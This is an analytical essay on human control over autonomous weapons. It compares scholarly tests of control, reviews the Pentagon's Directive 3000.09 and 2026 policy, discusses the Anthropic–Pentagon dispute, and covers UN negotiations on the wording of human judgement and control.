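Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their idea with a fictional story that raises a different problem. A robot vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital, and its commander has told it to ask before taking any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because this serves the commander's purpose of saving the soldier, and the commander approves the detour while it is under way. This may well be the right behaviour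 for an ambulance. But if the drone fired at a truck 90 metres from a house because this served the purpose of its order, approval afterwards would come too late to give the commander any control over the strike. A weapon would need limits that it could not override for the sake of the mission, and these would remove some of the initiative that the command model is meant to allow.

They also argue that responsibility never disappears, because a chain of human decisions always leads to a machine's deployment. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that criminal responsibility requires intent or knowledge, which a commander may lack. They use the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if giving some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and not giving that order would prevent it. The morning order gives the commander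 control over whether the drone attacks trucks that the software flags, but not over whether those trucks are armed, because on some similar mornings they will be carrying pipes. Holding the unit accountable might make the army improve its procedures, but it may leave nobody to put on trial.

### Operators as handlers

Wood compares an opaque AI system to a trained military dog. A handler can't see how the dog reaches a decision, but after months of working with it, the handler knows when it is likely to misbehave. Wood therefore thinks familiarity matters more than transparency. He wants future operators to be present while engineers train the software, to try to trick it, and to help find out after each mission what went wrong. In the field, they would have a duty to halt a strike that seemed too dangerous to civilians.

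Fifteen seconds may be plenty for this test. A handler who has often seen the software mistake loaded farm trucks for gun trucks might cancel within two seconds on a "gut feeling" they couldn't fully explain.

It is hard to know whether a handler's feeling for a system is reliable. Wood acknowledges that pet owners are not always better than others at predicting what their animals will do, that AI behaves unpredictably in new surroundings, and that one fault can spread through many networked weapons. A handler who got to know the software in a desert may misjudge it near a village or after an update. The *Vincennes* crew had a strong but mistaken sense of what was happening. Familiarity can also create attachment. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. He calls his approach a sketch and says only thorough empirical research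 could settle whether explanations would help or mislead handlers.

The table compares the four tests when the operator has only a cancel button and 15 seconds.

| Test | Is there real control over the attack on the truck? | What could change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bode and Watts | Probably not, unless the operator can check another source in time | A lookout who is already on the line |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | No | Software that suggests the truck and waits for a person to choose it |
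| Hepworth and colleagues | Yes, if the order set good limits and the army tested the drone well | A vague order or poor testing |
| Wood | Yes, if the operator knows the software well and is free to halt the attack | An operator who is new to the software |

Some of the tests would also weaken more easily in daily use. A crew that has seen 500 correct alerts may stop calling the lookout, and the unit may come to regard this as normal. An approval requirement built into the software is harder to drop without anyone noticing, although crews can still approve everything. An inspector could in principle check that requirement, whereas a handler's gut feeling leaves no record and a commander's order is usually secret. These are good reasons to prefer Amoroso and Tamburrini's model as a minimum, with the three conditions added, if the aim is to stop routine practice from gradually lowering the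 standard.

### Practice with false alarms

An army could train operators on a mix of true and false recorded alerts, then tell them which were which. Lyell and Coiera's review gives this some indirect support, since practice with a system that is sometimes wrong might keep crews from growing careless. Wood's advice that handlers should try to break the software has a similar purpose. However, Hawley saw Patriot crews repeat the same kinds of mistake in tests after the Army had taught them to question the system.

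The training takes hours beforehand but doesn't slow the response to an attack unless it makes crews hesitant. Crews could become hesitant if the army also inserted test alerts into real shifts. A crew that received 30 test alerts and one real one in a month would learn that almost every alert is a test, and might respond too slowly to the real one. If the tests looked artificial, crews would learn to recognise tests instead of mistakes. A false alert on a live weapon could also cause an accident, as the false missile track did in the F-18 case. A simulator avoids that danger but can't easily reproduce a long, dull watch.

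Puscas reports that some people are better than others at staying vigilant, so selecting operators for this helps, but error rates still rise with time spent on repetitive supervision. She describes proposals to keep operators busy by having them search for particular objects, investigate anomalies or respond to prompts to check the system. One expert told her that the tasks must be meaningful. A prompt that needs only a click would probably become another habit. Training also goes out of date if the software keeps learning, because the system may no longer behave as it did when the operator practised with it.

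### What the screen can show

A display could show how likely each alert is to be right. Suppose the software flags 100 trucks as armed, and 80 of them are. If every alert shows "80 per cent", the operator can't tell which ones to doubt. A more informative display might separate 60 alerts, of which 57 are right, from the other 40, of which only 23 are right. An operator who cancelled the attacks on those 40 trucks would reduce the number of unarmed trucks attacked from 20 to 3, but would also let 23 armed trucks through.

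The *Vincennes* case is good evidence that a poor display can contribute to a disaster, but it doesn't show that displaying a measure of uncertainty would prevent one. Puscas describes a design in which the system displays "I do not know" or prompts the operator for input. Her study relies on existing research and interviews with eight experts, so it is better evidence of what specialists recommend than of what works in combat.

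Such a display also works only if the software can detect when it is likely to be wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini mention software that mistook turtles for rifles in tests designed to expose its weaknesses, and *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* shows errors with ordinary vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side. If the software misidentifies the pipes with high confidence, the display will reassure the operator just when doubt is most needed. The operator might read a colour or a single word in a second, but interpreting a chart could take most of the 15 seconds.

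An explanation might help more if it points to something the operator can check. An operator who reads "long metal tube above the cab" can look for the tube, but "resembles known gun trucks" adds almost nothing to the alert. Puscas distinguishes explanations, which are given after the event and account for what the system did, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. She thinks transparency is arguably more useful during an operation, while explanations can improve later reviews and thereby help the operator understand more next time.

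Experts disagree about how much explanations achieve. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require systems to give reasons for their choices. Wood notes that systems with explanations can be as opaque in practice as those without, and warns that an explanation may create a false sense of security and weaken a handler's intuition. He accepts that it could help someone who already knows the system well. This seems plausible for the truck, because only an operator who has seen the software confuse pipes with guns would know to distrust the remark about a metal tube. Puscas reports a broader objection from some specialists in how people work with complex systems, who believe that a well-designed display only hides a system's complexity from its users.

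### More time or more people

Software could block an attack until a fixed time had passed or the operator had opened a second source of information. The accidents suggest that extra time helps only if someone can learn something during it. Another minute with the same false classification on the screen might not have saved the Tornado. But even a short delay might have saved the passengers of Iran Air 655 if specialists on the *Sides* had used it to pass on the civilian code they had just recognised.

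How much a delay hinders an attack depends on the target. For a fixed building that has been on a target list for years, an extra day usually makes little difference. The truck, however, moves 10 metres every second. A 10-second delay leaves 5 seconds before it reaches the houses, and a 15-second delay rules out the attack unless the army is willing to fire into the village. In this case, the army would be more honest to forbid the attack than to call it an attack with a waiting period. A delay can also fail because the operator just waits for the button to become active.

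A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer approves 20 out of 100 false alerts and rejects 10 out of 100 true ones. If their errors are independent and both must approve, the pair approves only 4 of the false alerts but rejects 19 of the true ones. If both look at the same misleading picture, the second reviewer may approve nearly all of the 20 false alerts that the first approved. The second reviewer may also defer to a senior colleague, or treat the software's agreement as independent support, as participants in the robot experiment seemed to do.

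*Lethal Autonomous Weapons* describes a case in which having more people involved did not prevent a disaster. In 1994, American fighters enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two American helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. A crew member on a radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter, but the crew member talking to the fighter pilots from the same aircraft did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. A reviewer with different information helps only if that information reaches the person who fires. The two also need time to talk, and 15 seconds is enough for one question and a short answer at best.

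### Limits on area and duration

A commander can also restrict where and for how long a weapon may attack. Suppose the army forbids attacks within 500 metres of the village, and the software can recognise a truck at one kilometre. The operator then has 50 seconds instead of 15, and the drone never fires beside the houses. A one-hour limit on the drone's patrol would keep it from attacking in the afternoon on the basis of assumptions made that morning. These limits take up no time during the attack, but they make the army miss some opportunities, for example when the software recognises an armed truck only after it has come within 500 metres.

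The history of the British Brimstone missile suggests that limits on area are not always enough. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, Brimstone can search for targets inside a box its operator has marked out. An earlier version, which worked only autonomously, did not meet the rules of engagement for Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept limits on area and time as a substitute for later control only if they are so tight that a person has clearly chosen the target, as when someone fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks.

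Limits also depend on accurate information, and a map may not show a camp that displaced families set up last week. Bode and Watts point out that air defence crews already work within limits on what their weapons attack, where and when, and the accidents still happened. They conclude that the interaction between the person and the machine is decisive. This may be true of a battery on a busy front, where friendly and hostile aircraft share the sky. For the drone near the village, a wide exclusion zone would probably protect civilians better than any of the other remedies, because it works even when the operator isn't paying attention.

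### When nobody could intervene

All the remedies that rely on the operator assume that the operator could make a difference. Bode and Watts object that some weapons unintentionally set their operators up to fail, and they quote Hawley's view that it is unreasonable to expect anyone to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Reaction time alone can make such supervision impossible. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone with perfect attention. An S-400 operator facing the maximum number of targets would have less time than that for each one, and no training could make up the difference.

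Training also can't help an operator who has enough time but whose only information comes from a misleading screen. Another limit is that operators on long watches become less vigilant when the system is reliable, which Puscas calls the automation conundrum.

Despite this objection, the cancel button can be useful. An operator who could not have prevented the first mistaken shot may still prevent the next one by switching the weapon off. Some of these weapons may also be acceptable. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles over open water may endanger few civilians even if nobody could stop a particular shot. But the person who can be said to control that gun is the captain who decides to switch it on there. Bode and Watts note that armed forces often blame operators at the bottom of the chain of command for faults in how a system was designed and used. If a navy counts a sailor with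 a third of a second to react as the human in control, it makes that sailor responsible for a decision that other people have already made.

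## What do armed forces' own rules require?

Armed forces' own rules could settle questions that the scholars' tests leave open, such as how long an operator must have to refuse an attack. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

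### Judgement without approval

The US government explained in 2018 that the "appropriate" level of human judgment differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even the functions of one weapon. "Judgment" is also broader than control over a single shot. A commander who decides where, when and why to launch a weapon can have exercised judgment in this sense even if nobody sees the target before impact.

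The definitions in the Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), rule out a general duty to approve each strike. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as the ICRC does, as one that attacks "without further intervention by an operator" after activation, and sets out how the services may develop and field such weapons. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, used the term "human operator", but the meaning is the same because the 2023 text defines an operator as a person.

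Officials and analysts have read the directive the same way. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for it, told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, points out that the directive does not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy.

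One of the directive's more concrete requirements is that a weapon complete its attacks within a time and an area that fit the commander's and operator's intentions, and otherwise stop or ask the operator for further input. If the commander of the munition over the country road had intended a one-hour search, this requirement would prevent it from circling until the farmers arrive. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander who intended a nine-hour search would also meet the requirement. Only the law of war or the rules of engagement could then forbid that search.

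The screen must show which actions the operator has to take and which the system will, and give clear feedback on the system's status. Such a display might have helped the Patriot director who lost track of the automatic mode in 2003. The services must also certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement, and teach them the system's limitations. This training largely covers one of Bode and Watts's conditions, that operators understand how a weapon chooses its targets and where it is weak. However, the directive doesn't require a source of information besides the system's own output, a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of targets per operator.

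The directive doesn't set an acceptable error rate either, so it doesn't contain the 95 per cent precision standard that the officer wanted before trusting a strike system. The Pentagon defines its duty as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That clarification is reasonable, because a weapon could avoid all unintended attacks by never firing. An under secretary oversees the setting of minimum reliability thresholds, so other documents may contain figures.

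### Two reviews and their exemptions

The services need senior officials to approve some weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and takes account of the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests.

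In the review before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the three officials check the test results. They must confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in how and where crews use it. A substantial change in the algorithms, targets or surroundings can require repeating both reviews. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

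Four groups of weapons don't need these reviews. The largest is probably semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected. Another is supervised systems that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks that come very quickly or in very large numbers. The other two are supervised systems that protect uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment. All four groups must still meet the directive's other requirements, including those on testing and training.

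The table applies the definitions to weapons and software from earlier sections, as if American forces had acquired them all. The Pentagon's lawyers might classify some of them differently.

| Weapon or software | Likely category | Senior reviews? |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone that locks on to a lorry the pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles under supervision | Autonomous, with a defensive exemption | No |
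| Drone that guards a village road and attacks unless someone cancels | Autonomous | Yes |
| Harpy that searches an area for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |
| Software that recommends targets to an analyst | Apparently outside the directive, if it is not part of a weapon | No |

The exemption for defensive systems covers the kind of weapon with the longest record of accidents. Patriot, for example, seems to qualify when it protects a base. The exemption applies only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, but a jet is equipment even with a crew inside. A new system with the same weaknesses that Patriot had in 2003 could therefore enter service without either senior review. The argument for the exemption is that officers already know these weapons well and need them against missiles. But familiarity seems a weak reason to skip a review, because the Tornado's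 crew died when a familiar system failed in a way that the Army had already seen in tests.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its targets. Choosing a particular formation of enemy tanks meets that test, but choosing a model of tank does not, so a manufacturer can't call a drone semi-autonomous just because its user told it to look for lorries. The services also can't avoid the reviews by adding a manual setting, since a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs approval. Commanders need approval from senior officials to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption. If American pilots flew drones that could pick out lorries by themselves, they could not switch on that feature without that approval. This rule is probably the directive's clearest limit on what crews do from day to day.

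The boundary is less clear for missiles that find their target after launch. They count as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The directive sets no minimum for that probability. A commander who expects a particular convoy at five in the morning might claim to have selected it, which is plausible if the seeker searches for a few minutes but much less so if it is still searching two hours later.

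The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out much of the software that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat this software, which links the steps from detection to strike, as a weapon system. That would extend the reviews to a part of targeting where software already influences many decisions. It would also create a practical problem, because programs like Maven change often and have many uses besides attack. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Noah Tan, 2026) argues for a more modest change, updating the existing definitions, at a time when people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

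### Has anyone used the reviews?

In 2019, seven years after the first version, a congressional research report found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When asked about this at a briefing for civil society in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual systems, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

The lack of known reviews could mean that the directive worked as a deterrent. A programme manager who must persuade three of the Pentagon's most senior officials twice may decide to keep an operator in the loop instead. It could also mean that the services wanted only weapons that were exempt anyway, or that officials held reviews in secret. To show that the directive restrained practice, rather than matching what the services already wanted, someone would have to find designs that engineers changed or abandoned because of it. Congress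 has asked for some of the relevant information by requiring, until the end of 2029, an annual report to its defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Experts who spoke to Breaking Defense about the 2023 revision thought it had turned a vague review into a procedure officials could follow, with a flowchart and a working group to advise them, but had added no major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association was more suspicious, writing in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* (2023) that the new version seemed designed to ease such weapons into the arsenal. Both could be right, since a confusing review may stop a weapon because nobody knows how to pass it, while a clearer one lets good and bad proposals reach a decision. Whether the review protects anyone depends on how often the three officials refuse, which the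 public doesn't know.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The directive covers the design and use of weapons, whereas targeting doctrine covers how staff choose what to attack. The Pentagon's unpublished April 2026 revision of that doctrine has a new chapter on the future of targeting, which describes a future in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, the document also states that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

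The same document says forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The doctrine also has new material on reducing harm to civilians, and suggests that AI could compare data from several sources to check whether intelligence is true.

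These warnings are sensible but seem to give staff little to act on. In the Minab case, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. They would not have learned from a general duty of caution that the software lacked this function, or that they had to look at a recent photograph themselves. The doctrine acknowledges the need for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but Bloomberg found that it does not provide them.

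The Pentagon official who told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions also said that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Patriot and Phalanx can do both in automatic mode, so the statement is accurate only if the official did not count them as AI or meant how forces use them. The official was describing current practice more than making a promise, so the statement does not conflict with the doctrine, which describes possible future systems.

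The doctrine complicates the theory of procedural norms. If officials wrote about AI that initiates attacks before crews worked with it, the document came before the practice and may help to shape it. But Patriot crews were already monitoring machines that initiated attacks in 1991, so the doctrine may extend an old arrangement from air defence to the rest of targeting, where speed is often less necessary. It is not known whether the drafters had Patriot in mind. A Joint Staff spokesperson said only that the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other lessons.

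### A revision due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It gave the secretary of defence, whom the administration calls the secretary of war, 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That period ended on 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year, its first fixed revision cycle according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

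By early December 2026 there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update. The Pentagon may have been late, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change and explain the reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the public will find out. The 2023 version is the latest known, and there is no basis for claiming that the Pentagon has relaxed its rules or that it has decided to keep them.

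The White House memorandum requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop could meet this definition, as could someone who reads a report the next day and changes the software. The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI. This can make commanders more careful, but it doesn't require anyone to look at a target before a weapon strikes.

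*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, contains assessments by two former officials, Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, who both find some merit in the memorandum. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, sees more continuity than change and thinks another update makes sense, though its merit will depend on its content. His main concern is the gap between the memorandum's wording and what people believe the administration will do, because accountability rules work only if those who enforce them respect checks on their power. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law. This would make them harder to change quietly, but Congress could easily copy the word "appropriate" into the statute.

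### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's response

Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. It argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that a human should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful" purposes. After months of negotiations failed, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which excluded it from military contracts.

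Two courts have since ruled differently under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that the company is considering asking the full court to review the decision.

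The majority based its reasoning on a different kind of reliability. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the court found that these restrictions had already blocked some government users' requests. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product.

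Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack the wrong people, and the Pentagon feared that one would not fire when soldiers' lives depended on it. The court decided whether the government had lawfully excluded a supplier, and did not have to decide which error is worse or how much control a person should keep.

The dispute also shows how much the existing rules allow. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy, doesn't require a person to approve each strike. If it did, it would have ruled out most of what Anthropic wanted to exclude. As it stands, "all lawful uses" can include a weapon that selects its own targets, as long as it complies with the law of war. The Pentagon may have had no plan to use Claude in that way and may have objected mainly to a company deciding the matter. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, welcomed the ruling because no private company would now "insert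 their opinions in the chain of command".

Bode argues that design can set a standard of human control before any public debate. In this case, a company used design to require more human control than the military's rules did, and the military noticed and resisted. The June memorandum extends that resistance to all companies by directing agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that none can disable or restrict an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with those that repeatedly act against its policies. The government had meanwhile found other suppliers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) mentions agreements in May with eight AI companies for use on classified networks.

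This makes developers less likely to set the standard for American forces by themselves. Democratic accountability is one argument for limiting their role, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board. The argument would be stronger if elected officials had set a clear standard.

### Do the rules change what crews do?

Rules can restrain a force when they are specific. The rules of engagement for Afghanistan led the Royal Air Force to modify its Brimstone missile, and the Patriot batteries stopped firing in 2003 once they lost the authority to do so. In both cases, it was easy to tell whether a crew had complied.

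The Israeli military's statement on Lavender and Habsora describes separate checks by an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander. This places the human decision closer to the individual attack than Directive 3000.09 does. The comparison is imperfect because the statement concerns decision support, while the directive concerns weapons, and American doctrine has its own steps for approving planned targets. The statement also does not publish Israel's rules in full, and it sets no minimum time for an analyst's examination. If +972's sources are right, officers reduced that examination to about 20 seconds.

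Time pressure can also weaken a rule without anyone changing it. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should review such weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

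Delay endangers troops under drone attack, and ten days may be enough to review a simple weapon similar to one lawyers already know. The memorandum also counts a delivery as a success only if crews can use the weapon lawfully and safely. But if a refusal creates extra work and draws attention from superiors, reviewers have a reason to approve doubtful cases. The easier action tends to become the usual one, which is also why a cancel button differs from an approval button. After a few years, an official who asks for a month might seem obstructive even when the weapon is new and complicated. The accepted idea of a proper review would then have changed, even though the legal duty to review weapons had not.

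The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could have a similar effect on a larger scale. Hegseth announced it on 30 September (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). It was still only a concept in October, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and its planners want it to begin work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, which doesn't mention the human role in a strike. The project is also creating career fields for robotics, so the same people might influence both how the services buy these weapons and who operates them. They could spread either careful or careless routines through all the services.

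Much of the American written policy seems vague enough that an operator with fifteen seconds to decide and one with fifteen minutes could both be exercising an "appropriate" level of judgement. The policy does require the services to test their weapons, train their crews and, in some cases, obtain permission from senior officials, which may prevent accidents. Its exemption for defensive systems largely matches what such weapons had done for decades before 2012. This suggests that the Pentagon wrote existing practice into its rules, although necessity would also explain much of the exemption.

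In its next revision of the directive, the Pentagon could require each service to record how long operators take to decide, how often they reject a target and what information they consult, and to give those records to the officials who review the weapon. This would be a modest extension, because the current directive already calls for monitoring how forces use the weapons that go through senior review. The officials' response would show whether the written rule restrains practice. It would if they ordered changes because crews were deciding too quickly, but if they simply adopted the average decision time as the appropriate one, the crews' practice would be setting the rule.

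## Have states agreed how much human control is appropriate?

On 4 September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed that autonomous weapons require "control and human judgment", but did not agree on how much of either is enough. The group is open to all 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. These states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The wording has changed several times since 2013, mostly because governments disagree about whether people must be able to control a weapon while it operates or only make a responsible decision to use it.

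### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate"

Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control" in 2013, using "meaningful" to exclude an operator who presses a button without being able to judge anything. Human Rights Watch (2018) later urged the expert group to negotiate a treaty requiring such control over a weapon's critical functions, and said openly that this would effectively ban weapons without such control. A government that wanted those weapons therefore had reason to resist the phrase as well as the treaty.

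In 2019 Russia and the United States objected to references to human control in the group's outcome document, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures* by the disarmament organization Reaching Critical Will. The guiding principles that the group adopted that year refer instead to "human-machine interaction", the extent of which can depend on the circumstances and the weapon. They also require humans to remain responsible for the use of weapons, but a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody could have stopped. At the 2021 Review Conference, states could agree only to acknowledge these principles, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

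In 2023 the states asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be legally binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drew up a draft, and by 2025 it contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that he asked delegates whether this phrase covered cases where people exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target. In September 2025 delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

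"Meaningful" control suggests a minimum that applies everywhere, whereas "context-appropriate" control suggests a minimum that can vary. A good argument for varying it is that a ship's gun over open water doesn't need the same supervision as a drone near a village. Amoroso and Tamburrini's model also varies the minimum, but it specifies which level of control each use requires. The diplomats' phrase, "context-appropriate", leaves that decision to whoever judges the context, much like "appropriate levels" in the Pentagon's directive.

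By the group's last session, "context-appropriate" no longer preceded "human judgment and control", and a separate paragraph dealt with context. Robert in den Bosch then proposed reversing the order to "control and human judgment". Delegates discussed this wording at length during their last week.

### Which weapons count

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its December 2025 draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Hours before the group adopted the final version, in den Bosch read out how delegates should understand it. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, and the group had not adopted proposals to base it on a system's purpose or primary function.

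By this reading, the definition does not exempt existing air defence systems. Patriot can select and attack targets in automatic mode, so it seems to qualify even when its crew approves every shot. A manufacturer also couldn't exempt a drone by promising that customers will use it only in manual mode.

The definition excludes systems whose targets people have already determined, including a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning or carrying out the attack must have identified the group themselves, such as a particular formation. Choosing a category and letting the weapon select targets within it is not enough. The Pentagon makes almost the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. An FPV drone that follows a lorry its pilot has marked is therefore probably outside the definition, while a munition that looks for any lorry on a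 road is inside it. Some drafting proposals would also have required people to determine the moment of engagement, but one delegation objected, in another United Nations transcript, that the essential question was who determines the target.

The definition also appears to exclude software that only recommends targets, because such software doesn't attack anything. The text therefore seems to leave out the kind of software at issue in Gaza and Minab, unless an armed force connects it to a weapon that can attack without further approval.

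### What the text asks of people

Early in the last week, delegates discussed a version of the central clause, on control and judgement. In that version, human beings exercised control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the expected effects of an attack that it would comply with international humanitarian law. An automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is not an official record, shows how differently delegates understood those words.

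Israel supported the reversed order because "human judgment and control" could suggest ongoing control over a weapon in operation. It argued that people may exercise judgement through design, mission planning and the decision to activate. Britain also preferred it, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a force may need. Pakistan replied that people carry out all such measures, and that leaving "human" off "control" might imply that a machine could control itself. Finland's delegate described such a possibility, saying that a weapon's onboard intelligence could abort an attack after a person no longer could.

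Norway and Pakistan objected that the requirement to "determine" that an attack would be lawful was too weak, while Israel objected that it might be too strict. Norway thought it suggested that a decision before activation is always enough, although the duty to take constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a commander could satisfy the clause by making this determination in good faith, even if people had little or no ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. Israel worried that the clause might require a human determination for each use, which in its view the law does not.

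Ireland proposed that people remain able to put their judgement into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and no person could intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway answered that the Irish wording required people to be able to apply their judgement to the weapon at any point where the law calls for one, and did not require constant control.

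Norway's and Israel's positions would differ in practice if the munition over the country road were still waiting for its convoy when the farmers were about to set out. Norway would require that someone be able to act on that change, or that the commander have limited the search beforehand so that no new judgement is needed. Israel would have the text require only that the use of the weapon be lawful, and leave the method open. A nine-hour search on that road might well be unlawful under either approach, but Norway's would make the force show in advance how it would stop the munition, whereas under Israel's an investigator might have to wait until a farmer had been killed.

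In den Bosch later summarised the result for a committee preparing the Review Conference, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. His summary is compatible with both Norway's view and Israel's.

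### Limits without numbers

The draft also listed measures for putting control and judgement into practice. The table shows how each measure would apply to the hypothetical drone guarding a road into a village, along with one objection to that measure from the same debate.

| Measure in the draft | What it could mean for the drone | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Legal assessment under a responsible chain of command | An officer answers for the decision to use it there | China found "responsible" too subjective, but was willing to accept it |
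| Limits on types of target, duration, area and scale | It patrols for one hour and never fires near the houses | China wanted to keep only the types of target |
| No changes to the mission unless a person makes or authorises them | It can't start attacking motorcycles because it finds no trucks | Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law |
| A way to deactivate it | The operator can switch it off after a mistake | China wanted developers to add this only "as needed" |

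These measures resemble the limits on area and duration that seemed most useful in the drone case, but governments disagreed about whether they were obligatory. Israel and Canada regarded them as tools to use where appropriate, while the ICRC and Bangladesh wanted them to be required. Norway praised an opening line that made them neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helped secure agreement, but two armies could follow very different rules and both claim to comply with the text.

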